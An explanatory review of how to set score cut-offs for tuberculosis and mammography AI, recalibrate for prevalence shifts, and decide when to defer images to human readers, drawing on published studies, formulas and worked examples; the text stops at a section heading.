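*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 commercial products on X-rays from a national survey in South Africa. The X-rays came from all 258 available people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and a random sample of 516 people without it. The table gives results for six of the products. The share flagged is for a population in which 2% have tuberculosis, the prevalence the team used in its own modelling.

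| | Cut-off for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity there | Share flagged | Sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.07 | 67.7% | 33% | 80.2% |
| Nexus | 0.48 | 67.1% | 34% | 89.1% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.23 | 62.7% | 38% | 86.0% |
| qXR | 0.18 | 62.3% | 39% | 80.6% |
| ChestEye | 0.08 | 61.3% | 40% | below 50% |
| CAD4TB | 0.03 | 55.7% | 45% | 64.0% |

Lunit and Nexus performed almost identically, but one needed a cut-off of 0.07 and the other 0.48. The scores look like probabilities and are not comparable between products. (CAD4TB reports its scores from 0 to 100, so its cut-off was actually 3.)

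Cut-offs did not transfer between studies of the same product either. In an earlier evaluation of the same version of CAD4TB, a cut-off of 50 gave 90% sensitivity. In South Africa, the same cut-off would have missed more than a third of the cases.

Within the survey, qXR also needed different cut-offs for different people. It reached 90% sensitivity at 0.14 for people who had never had tuberculosis and at 0.34 for people who had. Scars from old disease can raise the score. Even at the higher cut-off, the software flagged two-thirds of the people who had a history of tuberculosis but did not currently have it, compared with one-third of the people who had never had it.

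Qin and colleagues also modelled a programme that could test only 10% of the people it screened. Lunit, the best product, would then have a sensitivity of 75.2%. If the programme screened 9,000 people, 180 of whom had tuberculosis, it would run 900 tests and find about 135 cases. Lowering the cut-off to reach 90% sensitivity would take about 3,000 tests and find 162 cases, so each additional case would require around 80 more tests.

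The survey did not test people who had neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray. Some of them may have had tuberculosis, so the true sensitivities are probably lower.

### A new version in Vietnam

Updating the software can have the same effect as moving it to another country. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran an older and a newer version of Lunit on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*).

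| | Cut-off | People flagged | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 0.217 | 1,568 | 253 |
| Newer version, same cut-off | 0.217 | 2,138 | 270 |
| Newer version, new cut-off | 0.480 | 1,633 | 253 |

The median score had risen from 0.35 to 0.61. A programme that installed the update and kept its old cut-off would have needed 36.4% more tests, or about 34 extra tests for each additional case found. Raising the cut-off removed most of these extra tests. A programme could find roughly the right new cut-off without any test results by matching the two versions' scores on stored X-rays, as with mammography machines.

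The newer version also had a higher AUC, 0.78 instead of 0.76, but the improvement was at sensitivities between 25% and 75%. At 90% sensitivity, where a programme would set its cut-off, the newer version flagged slightly more people than the old one to find the same number of cases.

Most of these people had given sputum because a radiologist thought their X-ray suggested tuberculosis, so the collection has few clearly normal X-rays. Among everyone who attends screening, tests could increase by more or less than 36.4%.

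### Setting a threshold by laboratory capacity in Manila

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières used an X-ray machine on a truck to screen people for tuberculosis in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project chose its cut-offs for the CAD4TB software.

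The team began with 641 X-rays taken before it had the software. Radiologists had sent 224 of the people X-rayed (35%) for testing. The software's 224th-highest score on these X-rays was 27.03, so a cut-off of 27 would have sent the same number. The team chose 25 to catch a few more cases at the start. It also worked out an upper limit on referrals. The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from people the software flagged, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could flag at most 30/87, or about 35%, of those screened.

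| Cut-off | People screened | Flagged | Tuberculosis found, as a share of people screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 2.3% |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 4.9% |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 4.2% |

After two weeks, the referral rate was 37.5%, which was over the limit, and the team raised the cut-off to 28. That rate came from only 88 people, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 28% to 48%. The higher cut-off kept referrals just under the limit for the next eight months. The project also bought more testing machines and hired technicians.

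The evidence for the second increase was much stronger. The team counted the cases that higher cut-offs would have missed among the people it had tested with the cut-off at 28. The last column, calculated from these counts, shows how many extra tests the programme needs to find each extra case when it moves up from the row below.

| Cut-off | Tests | Cases found | Extra tests per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
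| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 57 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 30 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 10 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | – |

Raising the cut-off from 28 to 32 saved 402 tests and would have missed seven cases. Staff at first resisted lowering the sensitivity, but these figures helped persuade them. The manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases (25.9%).

The share of people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2% after the second increase. Seven missed cases in 340 would explain a drop of only 0.1 percentage points, so the rest must have come from chance or a change in who attended. People who scored below 28 gave a sample only if they had symptoms or a radiologist overrode the software, so nobody knows how many cases the cut-off of 28 was already missing.

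This approach is much cheaper than a full calibration study. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, a programme needs about 138 confirmed cases. If 2% of people have tuberculosis, it would have to test about 6,900 people for the disease, whatever score the software gives them. Geric, Qin and colleagues (2023) note in *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* that some sites lack the data and money for such a study, and that new versions of the software keep appearing.

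### The same test at different prevalences

The studies in South Africa and Vietnam aimed for 90% sensitivity. Together with 70% specificity, this was WHO's 2014 target for a triage test. (WHO published new targets for screening tests in 2025.) If π is the share of people with tuberculosis, a test that exactly meets the older target flags

0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.6π

of the people screened. Dividing this by 0.9π, the share who have tuberculosis and test positive, gives the number of confirmatory tests per case found.

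| People with tuberculosis | Flagged | Tests per case found | Cases missed per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.6% | 34 | 1 |
| 5% | 33.0% | 7.3 | 5 |
| 15% | 39.0% | 2.9 | 15 |

The laboratory's workload is almost the same at 1% prevalence as at 5%, because most of the people the software flags are healthy in both cases. But a laboratory that runs 30 tests a day would find about four cases a day at 5% prevalence and fewer than one at 1%. A programme that moved from a high-risk district to an average one would notice the fall in positive tests long before any change in its referral rate.

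Whether the cut-off should then move depends on what the programme wants to hold fixed. If it wants 90% sensitivity and the disease looks the same in both districts, the cut-off stays where it is. The cut-off moves slightly if the programme wants to keep the laboratory fully used, and has to rise a lot if it wants to use no more than about seven tests per case. At 1% prevalence, meeting that limit with 90% sensitivity would require 94% specificity. None of the 12 products in South Africa reached 70% specificity at that sensitivity, so the programme would have to accept many more missed cases.

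### Correcting a probability for a new prevalence

When a model gives calibrated probabilities, a hospital can correct them for a new prevalence with Bayes' theorem. Let p be the probability that the model gives a patient, π the prevalence in the data used to calibrate it, and π′ the prevalence in the clinic. The corrected probability is

p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

In the South African sample, one person in three had tuberculosis. Suppose a model calibrated on that sample gives someone an 80% probability of having the disease. In a population where 2% have it, the same X-ray would correspond to a probability of 14%.

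The correction also moves any threshold stated as a probability. If a programme wants to test everyone whose chance of tuberculosis is at least 5%, the threshold on the uncorrected scale is 0.56 where prevalence is 2% and 0.19 where it is 10%.

The formula assumes that only the prevalence has changed, and that diseased people and healthy people each look the same as before. The Munich X-rays break this assumption because the AI's sensitivity differed between inpatients and outpatients, which a difference in the prevalence of effusion alone would not cause. Tuberculosis screening also breaks it if screening finds earlier disease than a clinic does. Scores from commercial products also need calibrating before the formula is used, since a score of 0.07 from one product can mean the same as 0.48 from another.

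Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues set out a five-step procedure built on this idea in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*:

1. Estimate the clinic's prevalence, for example from medical records or epidemiological studies, and check that the disease causes the appearance of the image, as a tumour does.
2. Recalibrate the model on the old labelled images, weighting each class by its new prevalence divided by its old one.
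3. Measure performance by expected cost, using the new prevalence.
4. For each image, choose the answer with the lowest expected cost.
5. Test the result on images from the clinic.

A change in prevalence adds the same constant to the log-odds of every image. Temperature scaling alone cannot correct for this because it only divides the log-odds by a temperature, so for the second step the team fitted a constant for each class as well as a temperature.

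For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the expected cost per patient is

π′ × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − π′) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

and the fourth step amounts to flagging a patient when the corrected probability is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

A programme that considers a missed case 19 times as bad as an unnecessary test would test everyone whose probability of tuberculosis is at least 5%. This calculation leaves out the burden of human review.

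Godau and colleagues tried the procedure on 30 medical classification tasks. They trained on balanced classes and then made one class up to ten times as common as another. Recalibration cut the expected cost by an average of 25%, while thresholds tuned on the balanced data did not carry over to the imbalanced data. Of 53 papers they reviewed that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

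The team created the new prevalences by removing images at random, so the formula's assumption held by design. The experiment shows how much a hospital loses by ignoring a change in prevalence alone. It cannot show what happens when the scanner or the severity of disease also changes. In the experiments on dividing cells, methods that assumed only prevalence had changed made results worse.

### Two cut-offs with a human in between

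The thyroid system of Sadib and colleagues used two disease cut-offs and deferred images that scored between them. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general method for setting such cut-offs, the safety-aware ROC. A hospital sets targets for the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cleared patients who do not. The method then uses labelled local images to find the upper and lower cut-offs that meet both targets while leaving as few images as possible to humans.

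*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) reports that such a rule can help even when the AI is no better than the radiologists. In its calculations, the AI's opinion replaces the radiologist's only when the AI's score is very high or very low.

Kim and colleagues compared two commercial mammography systems on 1,000 examinations, 40% of which showed cancer. The first system had the higher AUC, 0.928 against 0.882. But when the team required an NPV of 100%, so that the AI cleared no woman with cancer, the second system cleared 290 women and the first cleared 167. With NPV targets below 95%, the first system left fewer cases for humans.

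A target of 100% makes the result depend on a single image, because the lower cut-off must equal the score of the lowest-scoring cancer, and one unusual tumour can lower it. Even then, with about 400 cancers in the sample, up to 0.7% of future cancers could score below the cut-off. The team found that radiologists were least accurate on the women whom the AI would clear, because they raised many false alarms. At the 100% setting, this group contained no cancers by definition, so false alarms were the only possible mistake.

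### Why these cut-offs must move with prevalence

Predictive values, and cut-offs based on them, depend on how common the disease is. Suppose 50% of images with cancer and 1% of images without it score above the upper cut-off, while 1% of images with cancer and 50% of images without it score below the lower one. If 40% of patients have cancer, 97% of the AI's positive results are correct, but if only 1% have it, 34% are. Humans read 49% of the images in both cases, so monitoring their workload would not reveal the drop.

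Rearranging the definitions shows how far the cut-offs have to move. To reach a PPV of a, the upper cut-off must satisfy

sensitivity / (1 − specificity) ≥ [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − π) / π]

and to reach an NPV of b, the lower cut-off must satisfy

specificity / (1 − sensitivity) ≥ [b / (1 − b)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The left-hand side of the first formula is how many times more likely a diseased image is than a healthy one to score above the cut-off. The left-hand side of the second is how many times more likely a healthy image is than a diseased one to score below the cut-off. The table gives the ratios needed for a PPV of 95% and an NPV of 99%.

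| Prevalence | Ratio for a PPV of 95% | Ratio for an NPV of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28.5 | 66 |
| 5% | 361 | 5.2 |
| 1% | 1,881 | 1 |

As disease becomes rarer, the PPV target soon becomes impossible to meet and the NPV target becomes trivial. A ratio of 1 means that the AI could meet the NPV target by clearing patients at random. One of Kim and colleagues' example policies, for high-volume screening, requires an NPV of at least 99%. In the London trial, screening found cancer in 0.79% of women, so a system that cleared every woman would have had an NPV of 99.2%, counting only the cancers that screening found. Kim and colleagues warn that their zones depend on prevalence and need local data. A screening programme would also do better to limit the number of cancers missed per 1,000 women, which is easy to interpret at any prevalence.

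An NPV of exactly 100% is the exception, because it requires that no diseased image score below the cut-off, regardless of the number of healthy images. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) describes such a cut-off for tissue samples examined during surgery. The team chose it at one site and kept it unchanged for tests on outside data. A change in prevalence alone would not make the cut-off wrong, but a new scanner or staining protocol that lowered the scores of diseased samples would.

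A predictive value is also an average over everyone on one side of a cut-off, and the risk for people closest to the cut-off can differ greatly from that average. In Tondo, 15.3% of tested people who scored 28 or more had tuberculosis, but under 2% of those who scored from 28 to 31 did. Similarly, a group of cleared patients can meet its NPV target even if those just below the cut-off have a much higher risk than the rest. The Tondo project avoided this problem by checking the results for each narrow band of scores before it moved the cut-off.

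## Dutch breast screening and the cost of a human read

In the Dutch breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a simulation by Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center. If the AI's uncertainty was low, it alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. If its uncertainty was high, two radiologists read the examination as usual. The team applied this rule to 41,469 examinations that a screening unit in Utrecht carried out between 2003 and 2018.

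### Measuring uncertainty and setting two thresholds

The AI finds suspicious regions, gives each one a probability of being malignant, and combines these into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* tests eight measures of uncertainty, some based on repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout and others on the ordinary probability alone. Verboom, Kroes and colleagues had earlier studied two such measures in *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*: how much the outputs vary, and the entropy of their average.

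Entropy worked best, calculated for the most suspicious region only. If p is the average probability that this region is malignant, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, and 0.47 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. A limit on entropy therefore sets two cut-offs on p. With a limit of 0.7, for example, the AI would decide alone when p was below 0.19 or above 0.81. Judging by its published examples, the team's limit was between 0.57 and 0.86.

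The rule also needs a threshold on the examination score, above which the AI calls the woman back. The team divided the women into two equal groups and used one to choose the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or calling back more women than double reading had. It then applied that pair to the other group.

| | Examinations read by radiologists | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women called back per 1,000 |
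|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| Uncertainty rule | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| AI score alone decides who is read | 91.1% | similar | similar |
| AI decides everything | 0% | similar | 52.8 |

AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* reports that the AI was less sensitive than a single radiologist at the same specificity (62.1% versus 69.2%). It could still handle 38% of the examinations because its AUC was 0.96 on those where its predictions were certain, compared with 0.87 on the rest.

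The AI missed one cancer that screening had found among the examinations it decided alone. The woman was 52, and the two radiologists had disagreed about her mammogram before arbitration. With one miss among roughly 140 cancers, the true share of cancers missed could be as high as about 4%.

Testing on separate women guards against thresholds that fit one group by luck, but it did not test a distribution shift, because both groups were screened at the same unit on the same make of machine. The team also did not measure reading time. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, and if their mammograms take longer to read, the radiologists would save less than 38% of their time.

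### Why the score alone saved so little

The rule based on the AI score sent the higher-scoring examinations to radiologists and cleared the rest. It could not call anyone back by itself, so it could never find a cancer that the radiologists had missed. Clearing even one cancer would therefore break a limit that allowed no fall in detection. The uncertainty rule could clear a cancer and still meet the limit if the AI caught another that the radiologists had missed. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 91.1% and 61.9%.

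A slightly looser limit can change the results. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated several rules on 122,969 Norwegian examinations, which a different AI had scored from 1 to 10.

| Scores that the AI clears | Readings saved | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women called back per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.1 | 32 |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 6.0 | 26 |
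| 1 to 9 | about 90% | 5.3 | 12 |

Clearing examinations with scores from 1 to 5 halved the reading and lowered cancer detection by 0.1 per 1,000, the same drop as with the Dutch uncertainty rule. This shows that a rule based on the score alone can send fewer than 91% of examinations to radiologists. It remains unclear whether the score is a better basis for deferral than uncertainty, because the AIs and the women differed between the studies.

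### Decision referral and savings that depend on a setting

The mammography company Vara sells a system that also divides examinations into three groups. According to Vara's *Decision Referral*, the software tags the least suspicious examinations as normal and gives no assessment of the middle group. For the most suspicious examinations, it provides a "safety net" by pointing to the suspicious region if a radiologist judges the examination normal, so that the radiologist can reconsider.

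In this design a radiologist makes every decision to call a woman back, whereas under the Dutch rule the AI alone would make 19% of those decisions. Verboom suggested that radiologists could check these cases too, since most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The AI would call back about 4.5 women per 1,000 by itself, so checking them would raise the share of examinations that radiologists read only from 61.9% to about 62.4%.

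A clinic can set Vara's software to tag the lowest-scoring 50% of examinations as normal, or the lowest 70%, so it can judge the AI only by the number of cancers among the tagged examinations, not by the share tagged. Widening the safety net also brings in more examinations of women in whom screening finds no cancer. Germany screens about 3 million women a year and finds about 18,000 cancers. A safety net for the top 2% would cover 60,000 examinations, at least 42,000 of them from women in whom screening finds no cancer.

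The workload savings in trials also depend on a setting. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, one radiologist read the examinations with lower AI scores and two read those with the highest. If a share s gets two readings, the programme saves

(1 − s) / 2

of the readings it would need for double reading. Double reading for a tenth of examinations saves 45%, and double reading for a fifth saves 40%. Even an AI with random scores would save 45% at the first setting. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, give MASAI's saving as 44%, which corresponds to two readings for about 12% of examinations. The evidence that the AI helped is in the cancers: the AI group had 1.29 times the detection rate of the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.51.

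A programme that copied MASAI's setting could expect a similar saving but might not detect a similar number of cancers. Across 14 studies of AI reading alone, Ciurescu and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.89 and estimated that the AUC in a new study could fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

Letting AI clear women without a radiologist reading their scans saves more work. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports a prospective study from March 2026 in which radiologists read only about a third of examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but the recall rate rose by nearly as much, and the extra women called back need further tests from the same departments.

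### When a human read is worth its cost

To choose between such settings, a programme has to decide how bad an error is compared with the cost of a reading. Let a be the probability that the AI is wrong about an image and h the probability that a human reader would be wrong about it. Let c be the cost of a reading and L the cost of an error. If the AI decides, the expected cost is aL. If a human reads the image, it is hL + c. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

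a > h + c/L

Suppose readers are wrong on 2% of images and an error costs as much as 50 readings. An image should then go to a reader when the AI's chance of error is above 2% + 1/50 = 4%. If that chance is 10%, leaving the image with the AI costs 5 readings on average, while deferring it costs 2 (1 for the reading and 1 for the reader's possible error). An image with a 3% chance should stay with the AI, at an average cost of 1.5 readings instead of 2.

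If readers never made mistakes, the cut-off would be c/L, as in the fixed-penalty rule that Franc and colleagues studied. Human error raises the cut-off, because there is less to gain from asking a reader who may also be wrong.

A single cost for all errors does not suit cancer screening. Fewer than 1% of women have a cancer that screening finds, so an AI that cleared everyone would be wrong less than 1% of the time, and a cut-off of 4% would send hardly anyone to a reader. A programme needs separate costs for a missed cancer, M, and a false alarm, F. Consider a woman whom the AI would clear, and let p be her probability of cancer. A reader with sensitivity s and false positive rate f should read her mammogram when

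p × s × M > (1 − p) × f × F + c

The left side is the expected benefit of catching a cancer, and the right side is the expected cost of a false alarm plus the cost of the reading.

The Norwegian simulation suggests a rough value for M. Clearing examinations with scores of 1 to 9, instead of 1 to 5, would save about 98,000 more readings and miss about 86 more cancers, or one for every 1,100 readings. Anyone who rejects that trade values a cancer found at screening at more than 1,100 readings, and higher still if the call-backs avoided are counted.

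If M is 1,100 readings and F is 5 (the cost of an arbitration in the London simulation), the cut-off is a cancer probability of 0.14%, or about one in 700. This uses Vara's figures for the average German radiologist, a sensitivity of 84.4% and a specificity of 94.0%. A higher M would lower the cut-off.

The Dutch team could not calculate its thresholds this way and had to search for ones that gave acceptable results. It classified 62% of examinations as uncertain although fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so the entropy did not measure the probability of an error. The cost rule requires probabilities that are calibrated on the clinic's own images.

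### When a 10% risk looks like 3%

Suppose a new scanner makes the AI overconfident, so that it estimates a 3% risk of error for images whose true risk is 10%. The cut-off is still 4%, so the AI now decides these images alone. For 1,000 such images, the costs are as follows.

| | Errors | Readings | Total cost in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides, as the stated risk suggests | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
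| Humans read, as the true risk requires | 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The clinic saves 1,000 readings but makes 80 more errors, and its managers would notice only the shorter queue. The statistical guarantees described for confidence scores do not help, because they apply only to images like those used to set the threshold.

The error affects more than the images in the example. If the scanner reduces the odds of every stated risk by the same factor of about 3.6, an image with a stated risk of 4% has a true risk of 13%. The AI would keep every image with a true risk between 4% and 13%. The clinic could correct this by lowering the cut-off on the stated risk to 1.15%, but it needs local images with confirmed diagnoses to find that figure.

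The new images may be harder for people to read too. If human error on them rose from 2% to 9%, the cut-off would be 11%, and it would be better to leave images with a true risk of 10% to the AI. A clinic that labels local images to recalibrate its AI should therefore have its own readers read a sample of them without seeing the labels, so it can estimate both a and h.

### A fixed number of readings a day

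The cost rule assumes that the clinic can always buy another reading at the same price. Most departments have a fixed number of readers, and on a busy day the rule may defer more images than they can read. The best policy is then to read the images with the largest difference between a and h until the day's capacity runs out. This is equivalent to raising the price of a reading:

defer when a > h + (c + λ)/L

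The extra price, λ, is how much one more reading would be worth that day beyond its ordinary cost. It is zero if the readers can read every image above the ordinary cut-off.

Suppose a department can read 100 images a day. Of the images that arrive, 4% have a 20% risk of AI error, 6% have a 10% risk, 10% have a 6% risk, 20% have a 3% risk, and the remaining 60% have a 0.5% risk. Human readers have a 2% risk of error on every image, and an error again costs as much as 50 readings.

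| Images arriving | Images above the ordinary 4% cut-off | Cut-off with 100 readings | Errors per 1,000 images, AI and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 4% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 6% | 17 |
| 1,500 | 300 | 10% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 20% | 23 |

On the day with 1,000 images, one more reading would go to an image with a 6% risk and would avoid an expected error cost equal to the cost of 2 readings. λ is therefore 1, and overtime is worthwhile at up to twice the normal cost per reading.

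If the cut-off stayed at 4% on the busiest day, 600 images would be queued for a human reading, but staff could read only 100. If they read images in order of arrival and accepted the AI's answer for the rest, they would prevent about 8 errors. Reading the 100 riskiest images instead would prevent 18. A department that cannot wait until the evening to rank the day's images can estimate the cut-off from the number of images booked and the scores of recent images.

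A capacity limit also changes the effect of a shift. When the limit sets how many images people read, only the order of the risks affects which images they read. A scanner that makes every stated risk too low but preserves their order therefore doesn't change the selection. It does hide the need for more readers, because the unread images look safer than they are.

### Whether humans correct what they receive

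All these calculations depend on h, which has to be the readers' error rate on the deferred images. This can be much higher than their average over all images. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto quotes Verboom as saying of the Dutch study that "with the exams that AI was more uncertain about, radiologists also made more mistakes."

Double reading had a sensitivity of 88.9% on the examinations where the AI was certain and 72.3% overall. Given how common cancer was in the two groups, sensitivity must have been only a little over 60% on the examinations that the rule would defer. Deferral was still worthwhile because the AI did worse than the radiologists on those examinations. But using the overall human error rate in the cost rule would have overestimated how well radiologists read them.

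The readers' error rate can have a large effect on total errors. In the invented clinic at the start, where the AI erred on 10% of images, the readers received 340 of 1,000 images and 30 AI errors went unreviewed. The readers add about 7 errors if they are wrong on 2% of those 340 images, and 34 if they are wrong on 10%, which is more than the 30 left by the AI.

Deferring more images can then make the combined result worse. Konuk, Welch and colleagues showed this in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. Laboratory examination of tissue had established each diagnosis. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the cases, with about 14 assessing each one. The team used these assessments to work out the combined result at every deferral rate, counting the AI's errors on the cases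 it kept and the doctors' errors on the rest.

Combined performance improved at first as more of the uncertain cases went to doctors. It then got worse, because the additional cases were ones that the AI usually got right and the doctors sometimes got wrong. The best deferral rate was 40% with one type of network and 5% with another. The team chose these rates using the same 278-patient test set on which it measured performance, so a hospital should not treat either as precise.

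Konuk and colleagues also kept data from two hospitals and 15 kinds of ultrasound machine out of training. The AI alone did better than the doctors on data like that used in training, but this advantage disappeared on the new data, and the best deferral rate rose. On images from the unfamiliar machines, the combined system still beat both the AI and the doctors by about 4% on the F1 score, with doctors assessing a quarter of the cases.

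In a different workflow, the AI and a less experienced doctor both assessed each patient, and an expert decided whenever they disagreed or the AI abstained. The result depended less on the threshold, but this workflow takes far more human time because a doctor sees every patient.

#### Case mix, fatigue and the AI's own suggestions

Simulations that replay past readings use real decisions, but doctors made them under different conditions. The Dutch radiologists had read every examination, including the easy ones that the AI would now handle. Deferral would hardly change the share of women with cancer among the examinations they read, at 8.6 per 1,000 compared with about 9 per 1,000 overall. Rules based on the score change it much more. In the Norwegian simulation, if the AI cleared scores from 1 to 9, about one in 19 of the women left for radiologists would have a cancer that radiologists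 had originally found, compared with one in 164 before. Radiologists might then look harder or call back more women, but a simulation that reuses their old decisions cannot show whether they would.

Readers' accuracy also varies within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. Their specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, which means about 11 more false alarms per 100 healthy women. A deferral rule that shortens each reader's list may reduce fatigue. But if the service cuts staff until the lists are as long as before, a larger share of each reader's cases will be difficult.

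The AI's suggestions can also influence readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment whose results were consistent with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The researchers advise setting thresholds so that the AI rarely marks a cancer as normal, since readers may dismiss a false alarm. But they warn against adding prompts, because more prompts were associated with longer reading times. Vara's evaluation did not measure how radiologists react to the AI. It used their real original readings and assumed that they would follow every normal tag and every safety-net alert.

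### Rules trained on human mistakes

Some systems try to learn from examples when a human would do better than the AI. They need a set of images with three things: the AI's answer, a human reader's answer and the correct diagnosis. In the approach called learning to defer, the network gets an extra output for "defer" next to its possible diagnoses. Training penalises an AI error on an image that the network keeps and a human error on an image that it defers. If readings are free, the best possible rule is to defer whenever

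probability that the human is right ≥ probability that the AI is right

which is the cost rule with c set to zero. Adding a cost for each deferral moves the cut-off in the same way as before.

Google's selective deferral system, CoDoC, leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged. It learns from the examples in which range of AI scores clinicians are more reliable than the AI, and defers images with scores in that range to clinicians. The range need not be centred on 0.5. If clinicians are good at dismissing the AI's false alarms, for instance, the range can extend well into the scores that suggest disease.

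Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, tested deferral using clinicians' actual diagnoses. On British breast screening data, the system produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, found as many cancers, and cut the number of readings by 66%. On lung cancer scans, it cut clinicians' work by 93% and false positives by 11%.

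Dvijotham and colleagues also claim that the system generalises to several kinds of distribution shift and to clinicians whose readings were not in its training data. The claim is stronger for new clinicians than for new patients. On a population where the AI did much worse, the system outperformed both the AI and the clinicians after training on 40 cases from that population. It is encouraging that so few cases were enough, but this shows that the rule can be retrained with little data, not that the old rule still worked. The 40 cases also have to include disease. At London's detection rate of 0.79%, 40 consecutive screening examinations would contain no cancer about 73% of the time.

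#### Trained rules and uncertainty scores under shift

A trained rule may learn patterns that hold only in its training data. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two trained rules with five uncertainty scores on 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. The study had no human readers, real or simulated, and measured only the AI's accuracy on the photographs it did not defer.

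Even on familiar data, the trained rules were hard to control. Slight changes to the training penalty for deferral produced very different deferral rates, and accuracy on the remaining photographs began to fall once one rule deferred about 15% of photographs and the other about 40%. One rule deferred mostly photographs with glaucoma, whether or not the AI would have classified them correctly. Plain softmax confidence and two methods that represent uncertainty about the network's weights worked as intended.

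The team then blurred the photographs, which made little difference. When they added noise instead, one trained rule mainly deferred photographs that the AI had classified correctly, and only the two methods based on uncertain weights still worked. One of these gave uncertainties so small and so close together that a clinic could hardly have set a threshold on them. Monte Carlo dropout did badly throughout, although the Dutch team had used it successfully, so an uncertainty score is not always a safe choice either. On real photographs from an unfamiliar camera, none of the networks classified glaucoma well enough for deferral to matter.

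These results do not contradict Google's, because Wundram and Baumgartner did not test CoDoC. CoDoC learns only a range of scores, so it has less opportunity to pick up misleading patterns than a network that learns when to defer from the images themselves.

#### Real and simulated readers

Researchers often simulate the human reader in these experiments, because few public collections contain readers' answers. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without the AI's advice. Up to ten radiologists had read each image, but not always the same ones, so the team combined their answers into one. They compared a classic rule, which assigns each image to either the AI or the radiologist, with a rule that can also assign it to a radiologist who sees the AI's advice. They repeated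 the comparison on two larger collections, where the unaided readings were real but the AI and the readers who had its advice were simulated.

| | 324 X-rays | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologist with AI advice | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Classic rule | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Rule with the advice option | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
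| What was simulated | nothing | AI and advised readers | AI and advised readers |

The classic rule improved accuracy only where the AI was simulated. The team simulated its errors by flipping correct answers at random, with a separate error rate for each finding. A real AI and a real radiologist tend to struggle with the same images, which leaves less to gain from choosing between them. Sun and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the classic rule overfit because the collection was small.

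The rule with the advice option did much better on the small collection, with radiologists reading 38% of the cases. The only input to one of its best versions was which of 14 findings was in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. It did not use the X-ray or the AI's answer, so it had in effect learned which reader was best at each finding. A hospital could write such a rule down as a short list and check it against its own radiologists.

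### Readers whose accuracy drifts

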